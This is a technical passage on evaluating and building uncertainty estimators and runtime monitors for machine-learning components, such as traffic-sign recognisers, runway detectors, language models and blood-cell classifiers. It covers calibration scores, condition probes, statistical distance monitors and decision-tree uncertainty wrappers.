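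Real estimators show the same conflict. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested ways of combining the estimates for successive images of one traffic sign. Multiplying the estimates, as if the errors were independent, gave a better Brier score than taking the highest estimate (0.0490 compared with 0.0588). It also gave lower total unreliability, because the highest estimate was usually much too cautious. But overconfidence was 0.0056 with multiplication and 0.0000005 with the highest estimate, so developers who compared only the Brier score and total unreliability would have chosen the more dangerous method.

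Splitting the Brier score into components can also mislead. In the study of hard boundaries, which tested pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, a random forest had a slightly better Brier score than a single decision tree (0.119 against 0.122) but an overconfidence of 0.059 against less than 0.000001. Part of this gap is probably an artefact. A single tree returns only a few distinct values, but a forest returns many. If each of the forest's values forms its own small group, the observed failure rates are mostly 0 or 1, and nearly the whole Brier score appears as unreliability. The study's results for "soft" trees fit this explanation, because they imply almost perfect resolution from little more than weather and viewing conditions. Comparisons of smooth estimators should use groups large enough to give stable failure rates.

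### Coverage and width for ranges

For numerical outputs, coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their estimated ranges, which differs from its meaning in refusal. Ranges meant to contain the distance to a sign 95% of the time should do so for about 95% of test images. Widening the ranges can raise coverage, and a range from zero to a kilometre would nearly always contain the true distance, so developers should also report the average width.

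The pinball loss scores a limit *q* that the true value *r* should stay below with probability *τ*. The loss is *τ*(*r* − *q*) if the true value is above the limit and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *r*) if it is below. With *τ* = 0.95, the loss for a limit one metre too low is 19 times the loss for a limit one metre too high. The sum of the losses for the upper and lower limits is smaller for ranges that are narrow but still contain the true value often enough.

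Average coverage can be high even when coverage in one condition is dangerously low. Suppose the ranges contain the true distance for 96% of images taken through a clean lens and 50% of those taken through a dirty one. If about 2% of the images are taken through a dirty lens, overall coverage is still about 95%. Developers should therefore check coverage within each condition.

### Wrong labels and the effect of answer length

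Every score depends on which answers are labelled correct. Changing the labelling method can alter the apparent failure rate more than it alters how well the estimate appears to rank answers. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap rule marked 25.9% of a model's answers to 790 questions as correct and left 36.5% ambiguous, while a language-model judge marked 54.6% as correct. The AUROC of the same uncertainty measure changed only from 0.571 to 0.599, and the 95% intervals overlapped. But an estimate calibrated to one set of labels would be badly miscalibrated on the other.

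Labelling errors tend to lower the best estimators' scores most. Random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so higher ones drop more. Flipping 10% of labels lowers an AUROC of 0.90 by 0.08, but one of 0.60 by only 0.02. Ilia and Aziz found a similar pattern with real judges. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the best measure was the confidence the model stated when asked. Its AUROC was 0.92 with human labels but averaged 0.81 with labels from good automated judges, while the worst measure's AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

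Random errors cannot explain all of their results. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, the measure that ranked last of seven with human labels had an average rank of 1.3 with the worst judges' labels. Ilia and Aziz recommend testing a judge in the evaluation where it will be used. Developers can label a sample by hand, compute each estimator's AUROC with the human labels and again with the judge's labels, and check whether the estimators rank in the same order.

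Answer length is one cause of systematic error. A common uncertainty measure is the negative of the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or part of a word). If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks more uncertain even if the extra words are harmless. Word-overlap rules also tend to mark longer answers as wrong. The measure then appears to predict failures because both it and the label depend on length.

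*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of labelling answers, across four models and four data sets. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with the other measures when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when they came from language-model judges. On 450 answers that four people each labelled, the judges agreed with the human labels more closely than the other labelling methods did.

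The paper recommends using language models as judges and checking them against human labels for each new task. If the same model judges the answers and estimates their uncertainty, its judgments and estimates may share errors, which would inflate the score. Developers can also include answer length as a baseline and compute AUROC separately for short and long answers. If an estimator does no better than answer length, its score is not evidence that it detects errors.

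### Test data that differ from use

If the test data are easier than the inputs met in operation, estimates can look calibrated in testing and still be too low in use. Suppose that in winter only 50% of the sign recogniser's images come from clear daylight, 40% from rain or darkness and 10% through a dirty lens. Its failure rate rises to 5.75%, almost three times the constant estimate of 2%. The estimates by condition remain calibrated if the failure rate within each condition stays the same. Developers can weight their test results to match the expected mix of conditions, but weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the test set.

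Groß and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they built their test set. They added defects such as rain, haze and dirt to photographs of German signs, choosing the combinations from 2.7 million realistic settings based on weather records and street locations. They also started each test sequence at a random point in the car's approach, because signs are easier to read up close. Representative data still contain few dangerous cases. Sicking and colleagues argue that tests of uncertainty should focus on safety-critical situations and on inputs at the edge of what the training data cover. Developers should report these results separately.

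Pooling results over several tasks can make an estimator look more useful than it is. Suppose a language model gets 5% of 1,000 arithmetic questions wrong and 45% of 1,000 legal questions wrong. An estimator that recognises only the subject and returns that subject's error rate has an AUROC of 0.77 on the combined set, but 0.5 within each subject. It can help to decide which subjects need human review, but it cannot identify which legal answers to check. Developers should report AUROC for each task and compare the pooled result with that of an estimator that knows only the task.

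### Too few failures

When failures are rare, the precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on the number of failures. With the 200 failures in the full data set, the AUROC of the estimates by condition has an approximate 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.86. A test set of 500 images would contain about ten failures, and the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.97, which is too wide to choose between most estimators.

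Small samples also bias calibration scores. Suppose an estimator is perfectly calibrated, all its estimates are close to 2%, and developers sort 500 images into ten bins of 50. The bins will average one failure each, but 36% of bins will contain none and others will contain two or more. The expected ECE is about 1.5 percentage points, although the true calibration error is zero. The same random differences between bins inflate the resolution and unreliability terms of the Brier score.

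*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives approximate sampling variances for the three parts of the Brier score, both for the usual estimates and for versions corrected for bias. The correction tends to increase the variance, so it cannot substitute for more data. Developers should report the number of failures alongside each score and give an interval, for example by repeatedly resampling the test set and recalculating the score. If the test set contains several images of each sign, they should resample by sign, keeping all the images of a sign together.

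### What researchers evaluate language-model uncertainty against

Most of the papers Liang and colleagues surveyed test uncertainty against correctness, and 81 of those 146 reported only ranking scores such as AUROC. These scores measure how well an estimate ranks answers by their chance of being wrong, but not whether that chance is 5% or 50%. An assistant that should decline to answer when the risk of error exceeds 10% also needs calibrated probabilities.

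In the few papers that test uncertainty against support from a source, most methods are meant to detect whether the model relied on the source, but the labels usually record only whether the source supports the answer. A model can give a supported answer from memory without using the source.

The survey also covers two less common targets. Three papers tested whether uncertainty identifies questions that are ambiguous, unanswerable or unlike the training data. Six compared two signals from the same model, such as its stated confidence and the consistency of its sampled answers. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but two signals can agree and both be wrong, so it cannot replace a test against observed failures.

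## Probes on inputs and operating conditions

A condition probe measures a component's inputs or surroundings. Because it does not use the component's output, it can run before the component does. Developers can also build one without labelled failures, since they only need to know which conditions the component is meant for or what its training data look like.

### Readings, alarms and probabilities

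A probe produces a reading, such as a brightness of 0.31 or a position 200 metres inside the German border. If developers set a limit, the probe can also raise an alarm when a reading crosses it. Neither the reading nor the alarm is an uncertainty estimate, because neither gives the component's failure rate at that reading. Developers need labelled outputs to estimate that rate.

Suppose the developers of the sign recogniser add a probe that raises an alarm when an image has few sharp edges, and it does so for 300 of the 10,000 labelled images in the invented data set. If the recogniser misread 66 of those 300 signs and 134 of the other 9,700, an alarm corresponds to an uncertainty of 22% (with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 26%) and no alarm to 1.4%. If it had misread only 6 of the 300, the alarm would be useless for predicting failures, since 2% is also the rate for all images. The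 probe's readings alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases. If fog caused the alarms in the labelled images, the 22% may be wrong for alarms caused by a scratched lens.

### Rule checks on operating conditions

The simplest probes compare sensor readings with fixed limits. A car might compare its GPS position with the countries in the recogniser's intended scope, and its rain sensor's reading with the heaviest rain in the test data. An assistant could check the language and length of a question. Developers can verify rules like these much as they verify conventional software.

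Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such rules on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. They used a neural network to detect people, represented by mannequins, on the landing site. The researchers limited its use to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a fixed area of an airfield. They set these limits because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the image, a tilted camera changes a person's outline, and images taken outside the airfield include trees and houses.

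On 587 labelled images from twelve flights, 74% of the network's detections were real people, and it found 51% of the people present. On images within the limits, these figures were 96% and 87%. Part of the improvement arose because the researchers deliberately made some flights far outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. Rules improve results less when a system rarely leaves its limits or only just crosses them.

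Some conditions have no sensor of their own, such as a roundabout with a car close behind. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, described driving scenes as graphs of lanes, vehicles and other objects, and counted how often each combination of nine patterns occurred in the training data of a route-planning model. For a scene *s* with *c*(*s*) occurrences,

competence(*s*) = [min(*n*, *c*(*s*)) / *n*] × [1 − complexity(*s*)],

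where *n* is the number of examples that developers consider sufficient, and complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects, the obstacles and the surrounding traffic. If *n* is 1,000, a scene with 200 occurrences and a complexity of 0.5 scores 0.1. The score correlated with the performance of a trained planner, but it is still a reading. A score of 0.1 does not mean that the planner fails 90% of the time.

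### Image properties compared with training data

Rules on height or position cannot detect a dirty lens, so developers also measure the image itself. Torens and colleagues used four properties, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- **Brightness** is the mean value of the pixels after conversion to greyscale.
- **Saturation** is the mean strength of the colours, which haze tends to lower.
- **Entropy** measures how widely the grey values vary, and serves as a substitute for contrast. If a share *p*(*i*) of the pixels has grey value *i*, it is −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8.
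- **Edges** is the share of pixels at which a filter finds an abrupt change in grey value.

The developers calculate each property for every training image and fit a smooth curve, here a beta distribution, to the results. They then choose cut-offs beyond which there were too few training images to trust the network. In operation, an image outside the cut-offs for any property raises an alarm. Each property adds its own false alarms, so cutting off 1% at each end of four properties rejects up to 8% of images that are just like the training data.

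Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. Suppose brightness and entropy usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below in entropy passes both limits, although hardly any training image looks like it. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two properties with standardised values *x* and *y* and correlation *r*, it is

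*d* = √[(*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *r*²)].

This gives 6.7 for the odd image but only 1.5 for one that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both.

Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape on their last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, whereas it never fell below 0.1 on flights within the limits. A probe that measured only the first three properties would have missed the blur. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose guidance they discuss, asks developers to monitor both the range and the distribution of a component's inputs.

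### Statistical distance over a window of inputs

A group of recent inputs can differ from the training data even if each input would pass a check on its own. For example, a run of fairly dark images may mean that the car has entered a region with longer nights. SafeML, a collection of statistical distance measures, compares such a group with the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications of SafeML ranging from detecting network intrusions to inspecting wind turbine blades with drones.

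The measures use the empirical cumulative distribution function *F*(*x*), the share of inputs with a value of at most *x*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two functions:

*D* = max |*F*_train(*x*) − *F*_recent(*x*)|.

If 10% of the training images but 55% of the recent ones have a brightness of at most 0.3, the distance is at least 0.45. The Wasserstein distance instead adds up the gap over the whole range of values, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

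A single image is not enough for this comparison. Its function jumps from 0 to 1 at one value, so *D* is at least 0.5 even for a typical image. With 50 independent images and a large training set, chance alone produces a distance above about 0.19 in one test out of 20. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) used a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference reliably. For a model that classified simulated driving as safe, moderate or dangerous, the analysis gave 91 samples. The team added a margin and used 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second.

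However, four seconds of video is a poor sample because successive frames are nearly the same. While a car waits at a crossing, the window may contain 120 nearly identical frames of an ordinary scene, which as a group look nothing like the training data. Longer windows reduce this problem but delay the alarm, and looking at a window as a whole cannot show which inputs the model got wrong, whatever its length.

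Developers also have to choose the distance at which the alarm goes off. Farhad and colleagues started from the distances they measured for misclassified cases and raised the limit in small steps, counting correct and false alarms at each. They counted an alarm as correct if the model was wrong on all 120 frames in the window and as false if it was right on 80% of them. The trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving. They left out the windows in between, so the results provide little evidence about gradual losses of accuracy.

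### From distance to an estimated error rate

An alarm discards most of the information in the distance. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, therefore converted the distance into an estimated share of wrong outputs, using labelled images of German traffic signs:

1. They corrupted part of the images with artificial fog and frost so that the recogniser made enough errors.
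2. They assembled batches of images, mixing correctly and wrongly classified ones in proportions from none correct to all correct.
3. They measured the statistical distance between each batch and the training data.
4. They fitted a curve, usually a second-degree polynomial, that gives the share of wrong outputs for each distance.
5. For a new batch of 50 images, they measured the distance and read the estimate off the curve. Distances below the smallest in the calibration batches give 0, and distances above the largest give 1.

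The probe calculates the distances using values from the network's last layer, because raw pixels separated the batches less clearly. It therefore depends on the component it monitors, although the distance method would also work with other features.

The researchers then rejected batches with an estimate above 0.5 and counted a rejection as false if the recogniser was wrong on less than half of the batch. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and new images corrupted by fog and frost, they rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed one bad batch. When they replaced fog with snow, 7 of 14 rejections were false and they missed three bad batches. With two kinds of blur instead, 5 of 13 rejections were false and they missed none. The researchers had fitted the curve to the relation between distance and error under fog and frost, which did not carry over reliably to other defects. The counts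 are small, but they are consistent with the recogniser tolerating some defects better than others.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates the method with 1,500 calibration batches. The uncertainty estimates ranged from 0 to 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs and from 0.88 to 1 for ten batches of house numbers. The recogniser has no class for house numbers, so an estimate near 1 is right. For a person detector, the estimates were 0.01 to 0.15 on photographs like its training data and 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from another data set. This is evidence that the method can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that the estimates are calibrated, because the demonstration does not compare the street-scene estimates with observed errors.

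Seven of the ten traffic sign batches received an estimate of exactly 0, which is overconfident because the recogniser can misread even familiar signs. Developers could use the failure rate measured on normal test data as the minimum estimate.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared condition probes with a monitor inside a neural network. The network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted a predicted box as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70%, and the whole image as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one.

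They connected three monitors in series:

- The **rule monitor** checked the aircraft's position and orientation against a standard landing approach. For example, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees.
- The **image monitor** compared brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with their ranges in training, as Torens and colleagues had done.
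- The **box monitor** used values from the network's last layer before the output. The researchers collected these values for correct detections in training, divided them into groups and enclosed each group in a box given by the lowest and highest value in every dimension. A detection outside all the boxes raised an alarm.

The rule and image monitors can reject an image before the network processes it, whereas the box monitor has to wait for the network's result. The researchers scored all three with the same measures, each as a share of all *n* images:

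safety gain = (wrong and rejected) / *n*,

residual hazard = (wrong and accepted) / *n*,

availability cost = (correct and rejected) / *n*.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's failure rate of 20.2%. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failure rate, rejected images | Failure rate, accepted images |
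|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Rule | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| Rule and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| Rule and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| Image and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

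Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of the images, or 39% of all correct outputs. Rejecting the same share of images (41%) at random would have caught almost as many errors, on 8.2% of the images compared with 9.7% for the monitors. The images that the rule and image monitors rejected were hardly more error-prone than the rest. The box monitor did better, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors.

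The rule monitor's weak result contrasts with the results of the drone flights. Dario and colleagues had removed images outside the standard approach from the training data, but the network did almost as well on such images as on the others. The network therefore still worked outside its intended scope.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted all the test images in five ways at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position and orientation did not change, so the rule monitor could not detect the corruption. The table gives some of the results, again as shares of all images.

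| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors caught, image monitor | Correct outputs rejected, image monitor | Errors caught, box monitor | Correct outputs rejected, box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

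Under mild Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel), the image monitor rejected practically every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. It did the same under severe noise, so its rejection rate could not distinguish a failure rate of 32% from one of 82%. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's failure rate, but the image monitor still rejected about 19% of the images, the same as without corruption. This blur probably leaves the four properties largely unchanged.

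Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, but they consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. This argument is stronger for a brief patch of fog than for a camera that develops slight noise that lasts for the rest of the flight.

### Unfamiliar inputs and errors are different events

The results for noise and blur illustrate a general argument by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Researchers often test monitors on how well they detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues object that this is a different task from detecting errors, because a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Whether an input is familiar depends on the training data, but errors also depend on the model, so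 two networks trained on the same images can fail on different ones.

It is also unclear at what point an input becomes unfamiliar. In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. As the researchers increased the brightness in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Developers would have to choose where on this scale to draw the boundary. Suppose they count images as unfamiliar from the first step onward, and test a perfect detector of brightened images on equal numbers of original and slightly brightened ones. The network misclassifies 6.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the slightly brightened images, so the detector would catch 76% of the errors. However, about 80% of its alarms would be for images the network had classified correctly.

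Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliar inputs in 54 scenarios, combining 27 data sets with two network designs. In the most favourable scenarios, the unfamiliar images showed objects for which the network had no class, so every alarm flagged a real error. In most of these scenarios, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network also misclassified familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs were not always the best at detecting errors.

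No condition probe can detect familiar inputs that cause errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look normal and produce a confident output, even though the network has not formed the internal features that correct outputs depend on. Detecting these cases requires a monitor inside the network, such as a trained activation probe.

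The main argument for condition probes is that failure labels exist only for conditions that somebody has tested. An estimator fitted on errors in rain and fog has no data on smoke, whereas a probe fitted on clear images may still raise an alarm when smoke appears. The runway study's results under severe noise support this argument. The image monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. Developers can build a probe without failure labels and still test it against errors wherever they have labels. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in such tests.

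### A failure bound for untested conditions

Developers cannot convert an alarm about an untested condition into a measured failure rate, but they can use it in an upper bound. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) splits the probability of a failure into cases inside and outside the intended scope. Since the failure rate outside is unknown, the calculation assumes the worst case, that every output there fails:

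P(failure) ≤ P(failure | in scope) × (1 − *p*_out) + *p*_out,

where *p*_out is the probability that the component is being used outside its scope. Developers can estimate this probability without any failure labels, for example from records of where a fleet of cars has driven and how often road signs have changed. It can rise slowly after deployment as the world changes.

If the sign recogniser misreads 2% of signs within its scope and 1% of its images come from outside, the bound is 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 3%. Suppose a GPS check detects 90% of the images from outside, the car ignores the recogniser's output for those, and there are no false alarms. Only about 0.1% of the remaining images come from outside, and the bound falls to 2.1%. The developers still have to measure how often the check detects a departure from the scope, but they can do this by knowing where each image came from,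 without knowing whether the recogniser misread it.

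## Statistical models of the error rate

A statistical error model estimates how often a component fails under given conditions. In a sign recognition system, a condition probe can detect rain, darkness or a dirty lens, but the system also needs the recogniser's failure rate in those conditions to determine whether a sign reading is reliable enough to use. Developers fit the model on labelled outputs and the conditions recorded with them. They do not need the component's weights or training data, so they can add the model to a recogniser bought from a supplier.

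The simplest such model is a table with one failure rate per combination of conditions. With many conditions, there is too little data to estimate each rate. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 images would average fewer than ten per combination. A decision tree works better because it divides the data only where the failure rates differ.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

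*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates a component's uncertainty while treating the component as a black box. In later versions, a decision tree estimates the failure rate from measured conditions, and a separate part checks whether the component is within its intended scope. *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* (Kläs and Jöckel) gives a wrapper's estimates for a speed-limit sign at 99.99% confidence. The risk is below 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim and below 1.7% there with 7 mm of rain an hour. For a car in New York, which is outside the intended scope, the wrapper returns 100%.

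To build the tree, developers first choose quality factors, which are measurable conditions that might affect whether an output is correct. Groß and colleagues used nine for German traffic signs: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For a language model, the factors might be the question's language, subject and length.

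An algorithm, commonly CART, then grows the tree from labelled outputs. It compares possible two-way splits of the data and keeps the one that most reduces the average Gini impurity. For a group with failure rate *p*, this impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if all outputs are correct or all are wrong. The 10,000 images in the invented data set have an impurity of 0.0392. Separating the images taken through a dirty lens lowers the average to 0.0348, while separating those taken in clear daylight lowers it only to 0.0374. The tree therefore splits on the lens first, and then separates clear daylight from rain or darkness. Since the impurity is twice the variance of the outcomes, the chosen split also adds the most resolution to the Brier score.

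The developers keep the tree's structure but replace its failure rates. They pass a fresh calibration set through the tree and count the failures in each leaf, the group at the end of a branch. They do this because the algorithm chose splits that looked good on the data used to grow the tree, so the differences between leaves on that data are partly luck. That data also often contains an unrealistic mix of conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI*, for example, varied the simulated weather uniformly to grow the tree but drew the weather for calibration from ten years of observations.

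Finally, the wrapper returns an upper bound on each leaf's failure rate, usually at a high confidence level. Kläs and Jöckel relate these steps to the parts of the Brier score. Splitting the data raises resolution, calibration lowers unreliability, and the upper bounds make overconfidence less likely.

Groß and colleagues let their tree grow to a depth of eight, merged leaves with fewer than 200 calibration images and used 99.9% bounds. The recogniser misread 7.9% of the test images. The wrapper for single images had a Brier score of 0.0661, which is 9% better than the 0.0726 of a perfectly calibrated constant estimate, and its overconfidence was only 0.000007. However, all the calibration images came from 392 recorded approaches to signs, each reused with 28 different settings. Images that share an approach are not independent, so the true confidence in the bounds is probably lower than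 99.9%.

A German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, published in January 2024, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*. The institute developed the wrapper and helped write the specification, so the example is not independent evidence that wrappers work.

### Leaf bounds and the cost of finer splits

Suppose the calibration set for the sign recogniser has the same counts as the invented data set. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bounds are then 0.65% for clear daylight (40 of 8,000 signs misread), 5.9% for rain or darkness (90 of 1,800) and 41% for a dirty lens (70 of 200). At 99.99% confidence, the bounds are about 0.87%, 7.2% and 48%.

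Every split puts fewer images in each leaf, which raises the bounds. The table shows how the bounds rise when the tree divides the images from clear daylight into leaves of equal size, even though the recogniser misreads 0.5% of the images in each leaf.

| Leaves | Images per leaf | Misread per leaf | 95% bound | 99.9% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 40 | 0.65% | 0.80% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% | 1.64% |
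| 40 | 200 | 1 | 2.35% | 4.5% |

The same recogniser looks more than three times as risky with 40 leaves as with one. A split is still worthwhile if the failure rates differ enough. Suppose the developers divide the 1,800 images from rain or darkness into two leaves of 900. If the recogniser misreads 9 signs in one leaf and 81 in the other, the 95% bounds are 1.7% and 10.7%, and the system can treat the two conditions differently. If it misreads 45 in each, both bounds are 6.4%, which is higher than the 5.9% before the split.

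More leaves also mean more chances for a bound to be too low. With 40 leaves at 95% confidence, up to two bounds would on average be below the true rate, which is one reason to choose 99.9% or higher. But high confidence requires a lot of data. A leaf with 200 images and no failures has a 99.9% bound of 3.4%. A bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, as in Kläs and Jöckel's example of dry weather, requires at least 4,600 images without a failure.

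The bound also applies only to the leaf as a whole. In clear daylight, a sign half hidden by a branch gets the same 0.65% bound as one in full view, unless the developers have a quality factor for hidden signs.

### Jumps at the borders between leaves

A slight change in a condition can move a case from one leaf to another and make its estimate jump. The study of hard boundaries gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. If the tree splits at 15 metres, the estimated risk may rise sharply, although the detector's performance has hardly changed. Both estimates can be correct averages for their leaves. But if the distance measurement is noisy, a car that brakes above a certain level of uncertainty could keep switching between braking and not braking.

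The researchers tested five alternatives to the single tree. A random forest averages many trees grown on different random samples of the data, so the borders fall in different places. A fuzzy tree sends a case down several branches with weights that change gradually. In the researchers' example, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belongs half to one branch and half to another, so leaves with uncertainties of 2% and 10% would give a combined uncertainty of 6%. A soft tree uses an S-shaped curve for the weights. The other two alternatives were a forest of fuzzy trees and a forest of soft trees.

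The evaluation of the methods used about 400,000 simulated cases. The detector was wrong so often that a perfectly calibrated constant estimate would have had a Brier score of 0.203.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.122 |
| Random forest | 0.119 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 |
| Forest of soft trees | 0.163 |

All five alternatives made the estimates smoother, but only the random forest improved the Brier score, and only by 2%. The fuzzy and soft methods smoothed the estimates most but had the worst Brier scores. They are also harder to check, because a fuzzy or soft tree of depth eight may combine up to 256 leaves for one estimate, while an engineer can follow a single path through an ordinary tree.

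Smoothing also weakens the statistical basis of the bound. The 6% in the example is an average of two leaves, and nobody has counted failures among cases halfway between them. Developers could sort the smoothed estimates into groups and count the failures in each, but this would create new borders. The study recommends keeping hard borders where the risk changes abruptly, by entering the condition as a category.

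A tree can also leave cases near a border undecided, which makes the remaining decisions more accurate only if the errors are concentrated there. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) tests classification trees that do this, with mixed results. On a data set of protein measurements in mice, an ordinary tree classified 71.6% of cases correctly. One of the new methods was right on 80.0% of the cases it decided, but left 34% undecided. On a bank marketing data set, another method left 72% undecided and was right on 81.0% of the rest, while the ordinary tree was right on 89.4% of all cases.

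### A wrapper for blood cells

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* applied the method to flow cytometry, in which lasers illuminate blood cells one at a time and detectors record light signals called marker intensities. Each recorded cell is called an event. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with one blood sample per donor and about 65,000 events per sample. The researchers used 33 samples to train the models, 33 for calibration (2,294,156 events in total), and 34 for testing.

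Four small neural networks each identified one type of cell: lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and three of their subtypes, B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. Each network had its own wrapper with 99% bounds. The baseline wrapper used only the marker intensities. The others also used the network's prediction, either as another quality factor in one tree or by growing separate trees for positive and negative predictions. Some added factors that depend on the rest of the sample:

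- density, which measures how many events have similar marker intensities;
- homogeneity, the share of events in the same cluster that received the same prediction;
- percentile, the rank of the event's marker intensities within the sample.

The table gives the Brier scores for lymphocytes and natural killer cells.

| Quality factors | Lymphocytes, one tree | Lymphocytes, two trees | Natural killer cells, one tree | Natural killer cells, two trees |
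|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers only (baseline) | 0.00311 | – | 0.00511 | – |
| Markers and prediction | 0.00286 | 0.00279 | 0.00486 | 0.00495 |
| With percentile | 0.00292 | 0.00294 | 0.00588 | 0.00590 |
| With density | 0.00259 | 0.00255 | 0.00462 | 0.00487 |
| With homogeneity | – | – | 0.00506 | 0.00439 |
| With density and homogeneity | – | – | 0.00438 | 0.00429 |

A constant estimate would have a Brier score of 0.00468 for lymphocytes and 0.00656 for natural killer cells, so the best wrappers improved on it by 46% and 35%. Adding the prediction also lowered the score from 0.00011 to 0.00010 for B cells and from 0.00048 to 0.00039 for T cells. Adding more factors brought no further improvement for B cells and T cells, and the percentile factor made the estimates for natural killer cells worse than the baseline. The wrapper with the best score for natural killer cells was more overconfident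 than the one-tree version with the same factors (0.00024 compared with 0.00010). The one-tree version may therefore be the better choice for medical use, despite its slightly worse Brier score.

Doctors usually need the share of each cell type in the sample, so the researchers added up the estimates for individual events. For the lower limit for lymphocytes, they summed the certainties (one minus the uncertainty) of all events the network identified as lymphocytes. For the upper limit, they added the uncertainties of all other events to the number of events identified as lymphocytes. Suppose a network identifies 20,000 of 65,000 events as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 0.5% for each of these and 0.2% for each of the rest. The limits are 19,900 and 20,090 lymphocytes, or 30.6% and 30.9% of the sample.

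In most samples, the range was wider in the direction of the network's error, and it usually contained the true share. Wide ranges also helped find the causes of problems. In sample 26, the network was right about a group of natural killer cells and the manual labels were wrong. In sample 28, two groups of cells overlapped, so a doctor would need a new blood sample or different markers.

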